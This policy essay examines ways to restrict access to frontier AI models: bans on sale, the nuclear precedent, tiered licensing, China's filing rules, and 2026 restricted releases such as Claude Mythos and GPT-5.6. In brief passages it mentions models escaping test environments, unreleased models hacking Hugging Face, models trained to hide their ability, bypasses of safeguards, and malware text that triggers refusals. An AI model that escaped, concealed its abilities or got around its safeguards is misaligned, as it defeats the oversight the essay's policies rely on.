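Aguirre's scheme would leave the public with the most access at present, because most of what people do with a chatbot needs little autonomy. It would restrict agents the most. OpenAI's dots already combine generality with some autonomy, and they would become harder to classify as tools as they became more capable and needed less supervision.

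### What a ban on sale would need

Lawmakers would first have to define which AI systems nobody may sell. Hassabis would identify frontier models by their scores on a set of tests. These scores relate directly to what a model can do, but a regulator gets them only after the model exists, and a developer could train a model to hide its ability. Aguirre would limit the computing power used to train and run models, which a regulator could check beforehand. But as training methods improve, the same computing power produces a more capable model, so the limits would have to fall.

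The ban would also have to cover free releases, since anyone can copy published weights. Companies that can't sell a model could still use it themselves to design drugs or write software, and then sell the results. This would keep the model away from malicious customers, but companies would still have a commercial incentive to build stronger models and rush their testing. To remove that incentive, a government would have to restrict internal use as well.

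If the ban covered products already on sale, more than a billion people would lose a tool they use. A government could avoid this by setting the threshold above current models. The public would then keep roughly what it has now, but the gap between its models and the laboratory's would grow with each new generation. The ban would also be hard to apply to foreign developers. ITPro asks why they would submit to American review, and finds only one incentive in Hassabis's plan, access to the American market. That would also be their only incentive to comply with a ban, which would have no power over a foreign company that gave its weights away.

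A laboratory with the only copy of an unusually capable model would attract foreign spies, so it would need strong security. Universities are poorly suited to this because they depend on visitors, foreign students and open discussion. The University of California did manage the secret laboratory at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, but on a guarded site with vetted staff. An AI laboratory would also have to prevent the model from escaping. Daalder cites the 2026 incidents in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI got out of their test environments. Hogarth proposes disconnecting the facility from outside networks, but then scientists elsewhere couldn't use the model remotely.

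Rules on publication would be awkward too. CERN's founding convention requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. An AI laboratory might copy CERN's shared funding, but being equally open would help others to build the same model. The laboratory would need one rule for the model's answers and another for its training methods. Mathematicians can check a proof, and biologists can test a predicted protein structure in an experiment, without having the model that produced it. But some answers, such as a list of unrepaired flaws in widely used software, would be dangerous to publish. Someone would have to review the laboratory's output before publication, which would delay the scientific benefits that justify the arrangement.

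The last requirement is a test for when a company may sell what the laboratory has made. Hogarth's standard of provable safety could amount to a permanent ban, because nobody knows how to prove that a large general model will never do serious harm. Companies could pass the review of up to 30 days that Hassabis proposes, but it may miss dangers that appear only after months of use. Aguirre would reconsider building more autonomous systems once people had the scientific understanding and the institutions to do it safely. He wants humanity as a whole to decide, but no existing body could make that decision on its behalf.

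### The nuclear precedent

The history of nuclear power is an example of such a test. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved nuclear work from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The government took ownership of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of the plants that produced it in quantity. Information about making weapons or nuclear fuel was secret unless the Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm.

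Companies and universities still did much of the work under contract. General Electric, for example, ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state. From August 1946 a government reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, also supplied radioactive isotopes to outside hospitals and researchers, who used them to treat patients and trace chemical processes in the body without needing a reactor of their own. This is a closer precedent than AlphaFold for keeping a dangerous tool in state hands while spreading its benefits.

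The 1946 Act also set out how the monopoly might end. Once a civilian use became practical, the Commission had to report on its likely social, political, economic and international effects. Congress then had 90 days to consider the report before the Commission could issue licences. Congress changed the system more thoroughly with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies build and own reactors under licence. The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964 and never gave up its monopoly on weapons.

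Daalder concludes that the world settled on global regulation and government ownership for its most dangerous technology. This is true of weapons, but for civilian reactors in the United States full state ownership lasted only eight years, and licensing has lasted for more than seventy. The 1946 Act is therefore a precedent for keeping frontier AI in laboratories for now, and the 1954 Act is a precedent for letting companies sell it under licence. Under the 1954 Act, the Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as make it safe, and in 1974 Congress split it up after years of complaints that it put promotion ahead of safety. A public AI laboratory that decided when to sell its own models would have much the same conflict of interest.

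The comparison fits less well on initial ownership. In 1946 the American government already owned the bombs, the plants and nearly all the expertise, so the law took no business away from anyone. Private companies already own the frontier AI models and earn money from them. A government that wanted a monopoly would have to buy or seize these models, then pay to train later ones without subscription revenue.

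Civilian and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, whereas a weapon typically needs about 90 per cent, and inspectors can measure the difference. Households buy electricity and never handle the fuel. A hosted AI model is partly similar, since customers receive only its answers. But the same model that corrects an essay may be able to find a way into a bank's computers, and only its safeguards prevent it from doing so when a customer asks.

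Software is also much easier to copy than fissile material. A plutonium thief gets a limited amount, and the owner can discover the loss by weighing what remains. Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, and the thief can then make unlimited further copies. Daalder accepts part of this objection, writing that nuclear weapons require rare materials and visible industrial plants, while the barriers to advanced AI are falling every month.

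*How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) treats advanced AI chips as the equivalent of fissile material. They are expensive and very hard to make, so governments could count them much as inspectors count uranium. Manufacturers could also build some of the rules into the chips, with features that reveal a chip's location, let it connect only to approved chips, or allow it a limited amount of computing before it needs a new permit. A government could then switch a model off by refusing to renew the permit. These controls are well suited to restricting training, which takes enormous numbers of chips. They are less effective against theft, because running a finished model takes far less hardware than creating one, and chips already sold without these features would continue to work.

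The American monopoly also failed to stop other states from building the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, with help from spies who had worked on the Manhattan Project, and Britain followed in 1952. The one serious attempt to prevent this was the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. Daalder blames its failure on the demand that the only nuclear power give up its advantage in return for a promise. The Soviet government objected that it would have to accept inspections while the United States still had its bombs. A consortium like MAGIC would face both objections, from the country in the lead and from those behind it. ITPro reports that China has already asked for a global AI organisation open to every country, instead of one led by the United States.

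### Stopping sales and stopping development

Most of these designs demand both that nobody sell the most powerful models and that nobody build them, though a government could adopt either demand alone. Hassabis's remark about leaving AI in the lab concerns selling, since he wanted research on general AI to continue. A bill in the US Congress from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is directed at building the most powerful AI, whoever would eventually use it.

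What to demand depends on where someone expects the harm to come from. A ban on sale would help against criminals who buy access to a model and use it to break into computers. It would help much less if the model itself acted in ways its makers didn't intend, because that could happen inside a laboratory, and it wouldn't stop a government from using the model against its own citizens or another country. Aguirre worries about both unintended behavior and government misuse, so he doesn't want even a public institution to build AGI for now.

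A ban on development has drawbacks that a ban on sale avoids. If the development ban applied to everyone, public laboratories would lose the model too, along with any discoveries that only a stronger general system could make. Aguirre thinks tools can provide most of what people want from AGI, including new medicines, but nobody yet knows how much a narrow system would miss. If lawmakers exempted the state, they would create something close to Hogarth's island, with the same need for security and for a rule about when to release anything.

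Bans on sale and on development also differ in how a government would enforce them. Sales are easy to detect because a seller has to find customers. A company can train a model in a data centre without announcing it, so a ban on development would need inspectors, records of where the chips are, and agreements with other countries. A ban on sale would also restrain development to some extent, by removing the income that pays for larger models. But companies could still earn money from products they made using their models internally, and a government that considered AI a military necessity would pay for it even if there were no customers.

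## The case for tiered or licensed access

Supporters of tiered or licensed access want to restrict an AI model's dangerous capabilities and leave the rest of the technology on sale. Most people would keep their chatbots. Someone with a good reason to use a dangerous capability could get access after a check, and a public authority might have to approve the strongest models before anyone could sell them.

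Much of the reasoning comes from Shevlane's 2022 account of structured access, in which a developer tries to stop people from using the model harmfully and from copying or altering it, because a copy could lack the controls on use. He compares this with laboratories that print DNA to order, which have to screen orders because a customer could in theory use the DNA in a biological weapon. Screening helps less as more people get their own printing machines, so some researchers also want manufacturers to build locks into the machines.

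OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 show how a developer can control use. The company allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and forbade others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It also wanted to stop outside programmers from building open-ended chatbots, though it would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. Shevlane cites documentation from 2021 for this. The following year OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT, to the public, which shows how quickly a company can drop tiers it set for itself.

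Hosting a model prevents direct copying, but a customer can still collect many of its answers and train another model on them. Developers can limit this by capping how many questions each user may ask. A determined copier would open many accounts, which is one reason to check identities as well.

Shevlane also wants hosted services to give researchers some of what they get from open weights. A researcher could send the developer a program that examines the model's internal workings, and the developer would run it and return the results. Customers could propose changes to a model for the developer to vet. Small developers may be unable to afford this, so he suggests a shared platform that would host many models and employ experts to decide who may use which capabilities.

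### Licensing the developer, the model or the user

A developer can run a tiered service voluntarily. Licensing adds a permit from a public authority, which can require one for the developer, the model or the user.

| What needs the permit | What the authority would check | A comparable rule | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Security against theft, risk assessments before training, records of incidents | Banking licences | A dangerous capability in one particular model |
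| The model | Test results and safeguards before release | Approval of new medicines | Harm from internal use before release |
| The user | Identity, purpose and ability to keep the tool secure | US registration of people who hold dangerous pathogens | Theft of an approved user's account |

Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed requiring a licence to release a frontier model widely and perhaps another to develop one. The release licence would work like approval for a medicine: the developer would first have to show that it had met safety standards. They thought a licence at release might come too late, because someone could steal a model before then, and developers use new models internally or give them to small groups of testers. Some developers might never release a model and sell only what they made with it. The hack of Hugging Face by unreleased models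 in 2026 is the kind of harm that a release licence would not cover.

A development licence would require security against theft, a register of incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. American law already has similar rules for some dangerous research. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone tests them, and most people who work with certain pathogens must register with the government, undergo a security assessment and accept inspections.

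Anderljung and colleagues also describe how a risk assessment could determine how a model is released. If the model posed no severe risk, frontier rules would add no restrictions. If the assessment was inconclusive, the developer would monitor the model closely, perhaps for a year, and keep its weights from high-risk parties. If nobody could reduce a severe risk to an acceptable level, the developer would not release the model and might delete it.

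Tiered access applies to models that have both severe risks and safe uses. One example is an assistant that can help create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape vaccine immunity. Withholding it from everyone would mean losing its help with vaccines. Under tiered access, the developer would check customers' identities, forbid some applications and restrict retraining. The developer would therefore be responsible for vetting users, whereas under a true user licence the state would issue the permits, as it does for pathogens.

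They considered licensing excessive for the AI systems of 2023, but it already had prominent supporters. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that Altman and Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, spoke in favour of it before the US Senate. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licence conditional on testing before release, risk management and incident reporting. Their proposal would also have allowed the regulator to audit companies that applied.

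By October 2026 the United States still had no such licence. An essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, criticised this and proposed that frontier developers should need a federal licence to sell shares to the public. To get one, a developer would need an independent evaluation of its models before deployment, and insurance and compensation funds in proportion to the harm it might cause. It would also have to let public authorities pause its training or deployment, regardless of its contracts for computing power. Companies already on the stock market, such as Alphabet and Meta, would need the same licence for their frontier work.

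The essay starts from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. It argues that insurance and compensation make this tolerable for a chemical plant, but nobody can pay for a catastrophe afterwards, so the state has to act beforehand. The essay was addressed to a Congress due to meet on 3 January 2027, but Anthropic went public in November, so refusing permission for a first share sale can no longer put pressure on the company. Congress could still require a licence for its models.

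The essay adds that licensing did not destroy the drug, aviation or nuclear industries. But a drug company tests a medicine against a specific disease, while nobody can list all the uses of a general model. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that regulators lacked a comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities. They also suggested repeating a lighter assessment about every three months, because users can make a released model more capable by connecting it to new tools, and a regulator that checked only before issuing a permit would miss this.

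### China's filing rules

China already requires many AI services to go through an official procedure. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, according to AGORA's translation. They exempt companies, universities and research institutions that offer no such service to the public, so a Chinese developer can train a powerful model and use it internally without filing anything under these measures.

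In China, generative AI services offered to the public must file if they could influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing", in which the provider files its algorithm with the national internet regulator and the service with the regulator's provincial office. Applications register locally if they connect to a model that has already been filed.

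By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed China's national filing. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) gives a total of 1,245 after additions in September and October 2026, along with 955 registered applications. These figures count services and applications, not models or companies. More than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by the end of June, so the rules have not prevented a mass market.

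The filings provide much less evidence on whether licensing would reduce catastrophic misuse. The rules cover security and data protection, but they also require providers to respect "core socialist values" and avoid prohibited content. A service could meet the political requirements and still help someone break into a computer. Because the procedure applies to the service, it also does not separate users who have good reasons to need a dangerous capability from everyone else.

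In 2026 China added rules for AI services that imitate human interaction. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and another when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. User thresholds suit harms that grow with the audience, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, but they would be a poor way to control a model that could help a single user make a weapon.

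Javan Online, an Iranian news site, reports that draft Chinese export rules published on 16 October would generally let foreigners go on using Chinese models through websites and cloud services. Chinese companies would, however, need a state permit to transfer the technology that would let others run or reproduce the most advanced models. The criteria for these models include using 10^26 calculations in training, having two trillion parameters, or ranking among the world's top ten systems on measures the draft does not name. China would thus be applying Shevlane's distinction between using a model and possessing it, but mainly to keep valuable technology at home.

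### A scheme with three tiers

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose a fuller system of tiers, run by regulators rather than developers. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would assign each AI system to a tier, and an international standards body would publish the criteria.

The proposal's lowest tier, AI for Learning, consists of systems with deliberately limited capability, whose weights anyone could download and use anonymously. AI for Exploration is for researchers, programmers and businesses that need more capable systems below the frontier. These users would register and face stricter checks on their identity and activity as capability rose. Full-Scale Frontier AI would be available only as a controlled service for vetted organisations and purposes. Its use would be recorded, and access could be withdrawn. The proposal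 also sets a ceiling on capability, above which nobody should build or deploy a system.

An assessor would score each system from 1 to 3 for capability (C), autonomy (A), the possible consequences in its field (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). The highest score decides the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A developer therefore couldn't get a dangerous system into the lowest tier by calling it educational. A moderately capable system could also end up in the frontier tier if it could act for long periods with authority over money or equipment.

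Toh and Jain express the general principle as X ≤ B(C, A, D, S). X is how widely a system is available, from 0 for no access to 1 for anonymous download. B is the most access acceptable, which falls as capability (C), autonomy (A) or possible consequences (D) increase and rises with demonstrated safety (S). They give no values for B, so the regulator still has to make the hard decisions.

Under this scheme, a student who wanted help with calculus, or wanted to learn how language models work, would download a small open model without giving her name. If she later wrote a thesis on autonomous agents, she would register for the exploration tier and agree to have her use recorded.

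A hospital might also use the exploration tier to draft letters to patients. It would register as an organisation and be responsible for how its staff used the model. To use a frontier model to search its network for security flaws, it would need to apply for the highest tier, explain the purpose and accept full logging. It would also have to keep patients' records out of those logs, or be sure that the operator could protect them.

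A security researcher works alone, looking for flaws in free software that thousands of companies use. She needs a frontier model to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) because maintainers often want proof before they act. A criminal would ask the model for the same thing. Toh and Jain want auditors and security testers to have access to both upper tiers, but the frontier tier is for vetted organisations, and she has no employer to vouch for her.

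The scheme would also change the mass market more than its promise of broad access suggests. Because the top tier includes every system at or near the frontier, people who now pay $20 a month for one of the best models would have to use a weaker one. OpenAI's dots might move to a higher tier because of their autonomy alone. For ordinary customers, this would resemble a ban on selling frontier models, although far more organisations could use them than under Hogarth's island.

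### Giving defenders access first

Computer security offers a more specific argument for tiers, because the people who repair a flaw benefit from finding it before an attacker does. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls its version of tiered access "differential access". Its *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* proposes limiting access to high-risk capabilities while actively helping defenders adopt AI.

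The institute's scheme for developers has three levels of restriction. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, sometimes with open weights or financial help. For riskier capabilities, they would check users and give different groups different permissions. They would deny access to the most dangerous capabilities by default, such as one that gave an ordinary criminal the hacking ability of a state, but make exceptions for a few defenders. Refusing everyone would also be risky, because an attacker might steal the model or build something similar while defenders had no experience with it.

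A developer would choose which defenders get access by how many others depend on them and how securely they can use the model. Makers of operating systems would be among the first, even though they already have good security teams, because one fix to an operating system protects every hospital that installs it. A hospital might lack specialists, and its login details could be easier to steal, so it would often benefit more from its suppliers' access than from its own.

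The lone researcher would do better here than under Toh and Jain's scheme. Trusted security researchers could get partial access, enough to show that a flaw is exploitable but not to plan an attack on a chosen target. For the most dangerous models, a government or another operator could keep the model to itself and run simulated attacks on organisations that asked for them. A water company, for example, would receive a list of its weaknesses without handling the model.

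Developers began to put versions of this into practice in 2026. According to Lawfare, Anthropic gave access to a small group, while OpenAI let qualifying defenders into graded tiers, but neither company had a concrete strategy for making access useful to the organisations that most needed help. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, consider Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent valuable but too limited, and want a federal programme to extend them.

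R Street's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* argues that finding and repairing flaws protects people better than tiering access to AI tools. But defenders-first access is meant to give those tools to the people who do the repairs. The objection is stronger where companies take so long to install fixes that the defenders' head start runs out.

### What a check on users can achieve

All these schemes depend on someone deciding which applicants to trust. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a restricted tier and 100 of them are malicious. If screening refuses 90 per cent of the malicious applicants and 5 per cent of the honest ones, it admits 10 malicious applicants and refuses 4,995 honest ones.

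The check would reduce the share of malicious users from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. But about 98 per cent of the 5,085 people refused would be honest, because honest applicants far outnumber malicious ones. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that someone is malicious, and applicants need a way to appeal.

Appeals also give malicious applicants a second chance. If everyone who was refused in this example appealed, and the reviewers reinstated 80 per cent of the honest people and 10 per cent of the malicious ones, 3,996 more honest people would get in. Another 9 malicious people would also get in, almost doubling the number of malicious people admitted to 19. The reviewers would need new evidence, such as a reference from a software project. The service would also have to recognise people who reapply under another name. A malicious applicant with an independent one-in-ten chance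 each time would have a 52 per cent chance of getting in within seven tries.

The service would still have to monitor people after admitting them. Suppose an automatic monitor flags 9 of the 10 malicious users and 1 per cent of the honest ones, before any appeals. That 1 per cent would be 949 people, so banning everyone flagged would mostly punish the innocent. Staff could instead pause the suspicious activity while they investigated. They would also need to watch for stolen accounts, because a thief who takes over an approved account bypasses the admission check.

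Whether ten malicious users are acceptable depends on what each can do. If each could commit a limited fraud, the check would prevent roughly 90 per cent of the harm. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster, there would still be a 65 per cent chance of at least one. The skilled attackers may also be the ones who know how to pass the check. Vetting many people is therefore a reasonable way to control access to tools for finding software flaws, but not to a capability that could let one user start a pandemic.

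### Objections to tiers and licences

Critics doubt that anyone can separate dangerous capabilities from useful ones. A model that can test a hospital's defences can use the same skills to attack them, so removing those skills would take them from defenders too. Supporters reply that vetting users makes removal unnecessary. Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes that make their models less likely to refuse authorised security work, according to *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* by WWT, an IT company that advises businesses on security. WWT says that models with ordinary safeguards often refuse to analyse malware, and that some attackers now put text in their malware to trigger these refusals.

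But vetting doesn't reveal what an approved user intends. A researcher may write an exploit for honest reasons and later sell it. The developer can reduce this danger by limiting which systems an approved user may test and checking who owns them. This would be harder in biology, where there may be no owner to ask.

Licensing could also favour established companies, which can afford lawyers and long tests, over new ones. OpenAI was already a leading developer when Altman spoke in favour of licences. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen incumbents and that a regulator without enough expertise may come to depend on the industry. They suggest subsidies for smaller developers, independent advice for regulators and a waiting period before former regulators can work for the companies they supervised. A high threshold for licensing would also help, by exempting start-ups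 that can't afford to train a frontier model. But it wouldn't protect well-funded challengers close to the frontier, the competitors that established companies have most reason to fear.

Checks on users tend to favour large institutions, even when nobody intends it. A bank has a registration number, a security certificate and a legal department, while a volunteer who maintains important free software may have none of these. An AI developer could accept other evidence, such as a record of reporting flaws responsibly, and a government could pay to vet and train small organisations. Both take staff time, so the developer will be tempted to approve a few well-known customers instead.

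The inequality is greater between countries. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) describes how British and European institutions obtained or were offered access to restricted models, while most of the world had none. Hospitals elsewhere may run the same software and face the same attackers. They would benefit when an American company repaired its operating system, but perhaps nobody with access would examine a program used only in their country.

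Some critics would avoid these problems by giving everyone the weights, which they call democratising AI. Shevlane replies that open weights let each person use a model but give them no say in how anyone else uses it. His argument therefore supports public control over the tiers, and does little to justify a company setting them alone.

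## How restricted releases worked in 2026

Between April and September 2026, American developers and the US government restricted access to a series of new frontier models. Sometimes the developer decided who could use a model and sometimes the government did, under rules that changed from one release to the next.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April and chose not to offer it to the public. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company's reason, which was that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes this ability to the model's general skill with complex software, which also makes it good at repairing flaws.

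Anthropic gave defenders access through Project Glasswing. Its launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. Participants paid $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. OpenAI charged $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model it previewed in June. Anthropic offset the price with up to $100 million in credits, which would have been about $2 million for each of the first 50 organisations if divided equally. It also promised $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

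On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. By then, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The new members included power, water and healthcare organisations, and many suppliers of software that others rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

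Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools, so 200 was a small start. It also expected many other developers to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. But it said it couldn't yet offer the model to everyone because it didn't have safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse and, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

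One week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Government and private testers had been trying to break these safeguards for weeks, so work on them must have been well advanced when Anthropic said that nobody had the necessary safeguards.

The public therefore waited about two months for a model of this class. Anthropic has kept restrictions on the versions with fewer safeguards. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists the earlier Mythos 5.1 as available only to a small set of vetted organisations.

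### The executive order of 2 June

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Donald Trump signed an order that gave the government a role in such decisions. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for reviewing new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

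A participating developer would let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The order sets no limit on how long the public waits after the partners get the model. According to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, a draft from May had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

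The order justifies these measures by saying that advanced AI raises new national security concerns and that the government wants to strengthen public and private computer systems against attack. It tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. This resembles the differential access that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed. The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence for developing or releasing these models.

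### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give either model to any foreign national without a licence, even inside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

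The order was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell an individual company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. American export rules can also treat giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

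News Times (2026), republishing a Bloomberg report, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The government's more specific concern, which emerged through other channels, was that Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

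Anthropic replied that other companies' models could already do everything the report showed, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It later tested several weaker models and said they could reproduce the results, though it had an obvious interest in the outcome. It didn't object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to define that power in law, with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

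Officials had earlier raised no objection when Anthropic told them about the planned release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information. The Pentagon had already classified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, so critics suspected that the order was partly a punishment. In a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress asked the Commerce Department which laws it was relying on and whether it had followed the required consultation process.

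The department began to relent on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees no longer needed a licence. The State of AI, citing Reuters, puts the number of organisations at more than 100. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

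The version with fewer safeguards came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. This order makes sense if a government trusts its check on users more than the model's own protections. Tiered access follows the same reasoning, although here the government approved the list of users.

On 30 June Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. Mythos 5 was available again only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

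According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and computing power for official tests. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating such bypasses, so that companies and governments could agree on which require action.

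Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards and the ones in place when the secretary ordered the restriction, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

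### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The restriction covered the whole GPT-5.6 family, including the cheapest model, Luna, and the more powerful Sol.

In a memo reported by The Information, Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The idea of a phased release came from talks with the White House's cyber and science offices. Lutnick then phoned Altman and warned him not to proceed without approval from more agencies.

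An unnamed source explained the administration's reason to Axios, saying that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the government wanted to be sure of its safeguards. The blogger thezvi quotes the source in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* but doubts the comparison, because a model can reproduce some of Mythos's findings without matching its overall ability. More generally, officials said they wanted early access to frontier models to identify threats ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

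OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell short of "Critical", the most serious level of hacking ability in its internal safety rules. The company still thought a phased release was sensible because tests can't cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

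Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI argued in its post that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from businesses, defenders and foreign partners who need them. The company accepted the limit as the quickest way to a general release.

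On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and the restriction ended on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

OpenAI was formally free to refuse the request, but the Commerce Department had just forced its main competitor's best models offline. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, calls that earlier order an implicit threat to every later release. OpenAI hasn't said it felt threatened, but Lutnick's call makes it hard to see the request as an ordinary invitation to cooperate.

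### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI restricted particular functions of its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, more than the model as a whole. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identified it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities.

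OpenAI gave selected organisations access to Astra from 3 September. Its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that API users and customers on ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans would get access within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking. OpenAI planned to give more defenders a version with looser safeguards through its Daybreak programme. Ordinary subscribers could therefore use a model that OpenAI considered more dangerous than GPT-5.6, and would notice the restriction only when asking for certain kinds of help.

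Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted access at first (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, 2026). By the autumn, all three leading American developers had each started a major release with a limited group of users.

### The rules after the summer

No public rule had replaced case-by-case decisions by mid-October 2026. The government finished the voluntary framework required by the June order in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Because the framework is secret, outsiders would also find it hard to detect any later change to it.

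*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had read the framework, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer could therefore be preparing a release without knowing the standards that its larger competitors expect to meet. In September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for the framework to be published.

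On 29 September, Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Its measures might make a company more careful, but they don't determine who may use a new model or how long a government review may take.

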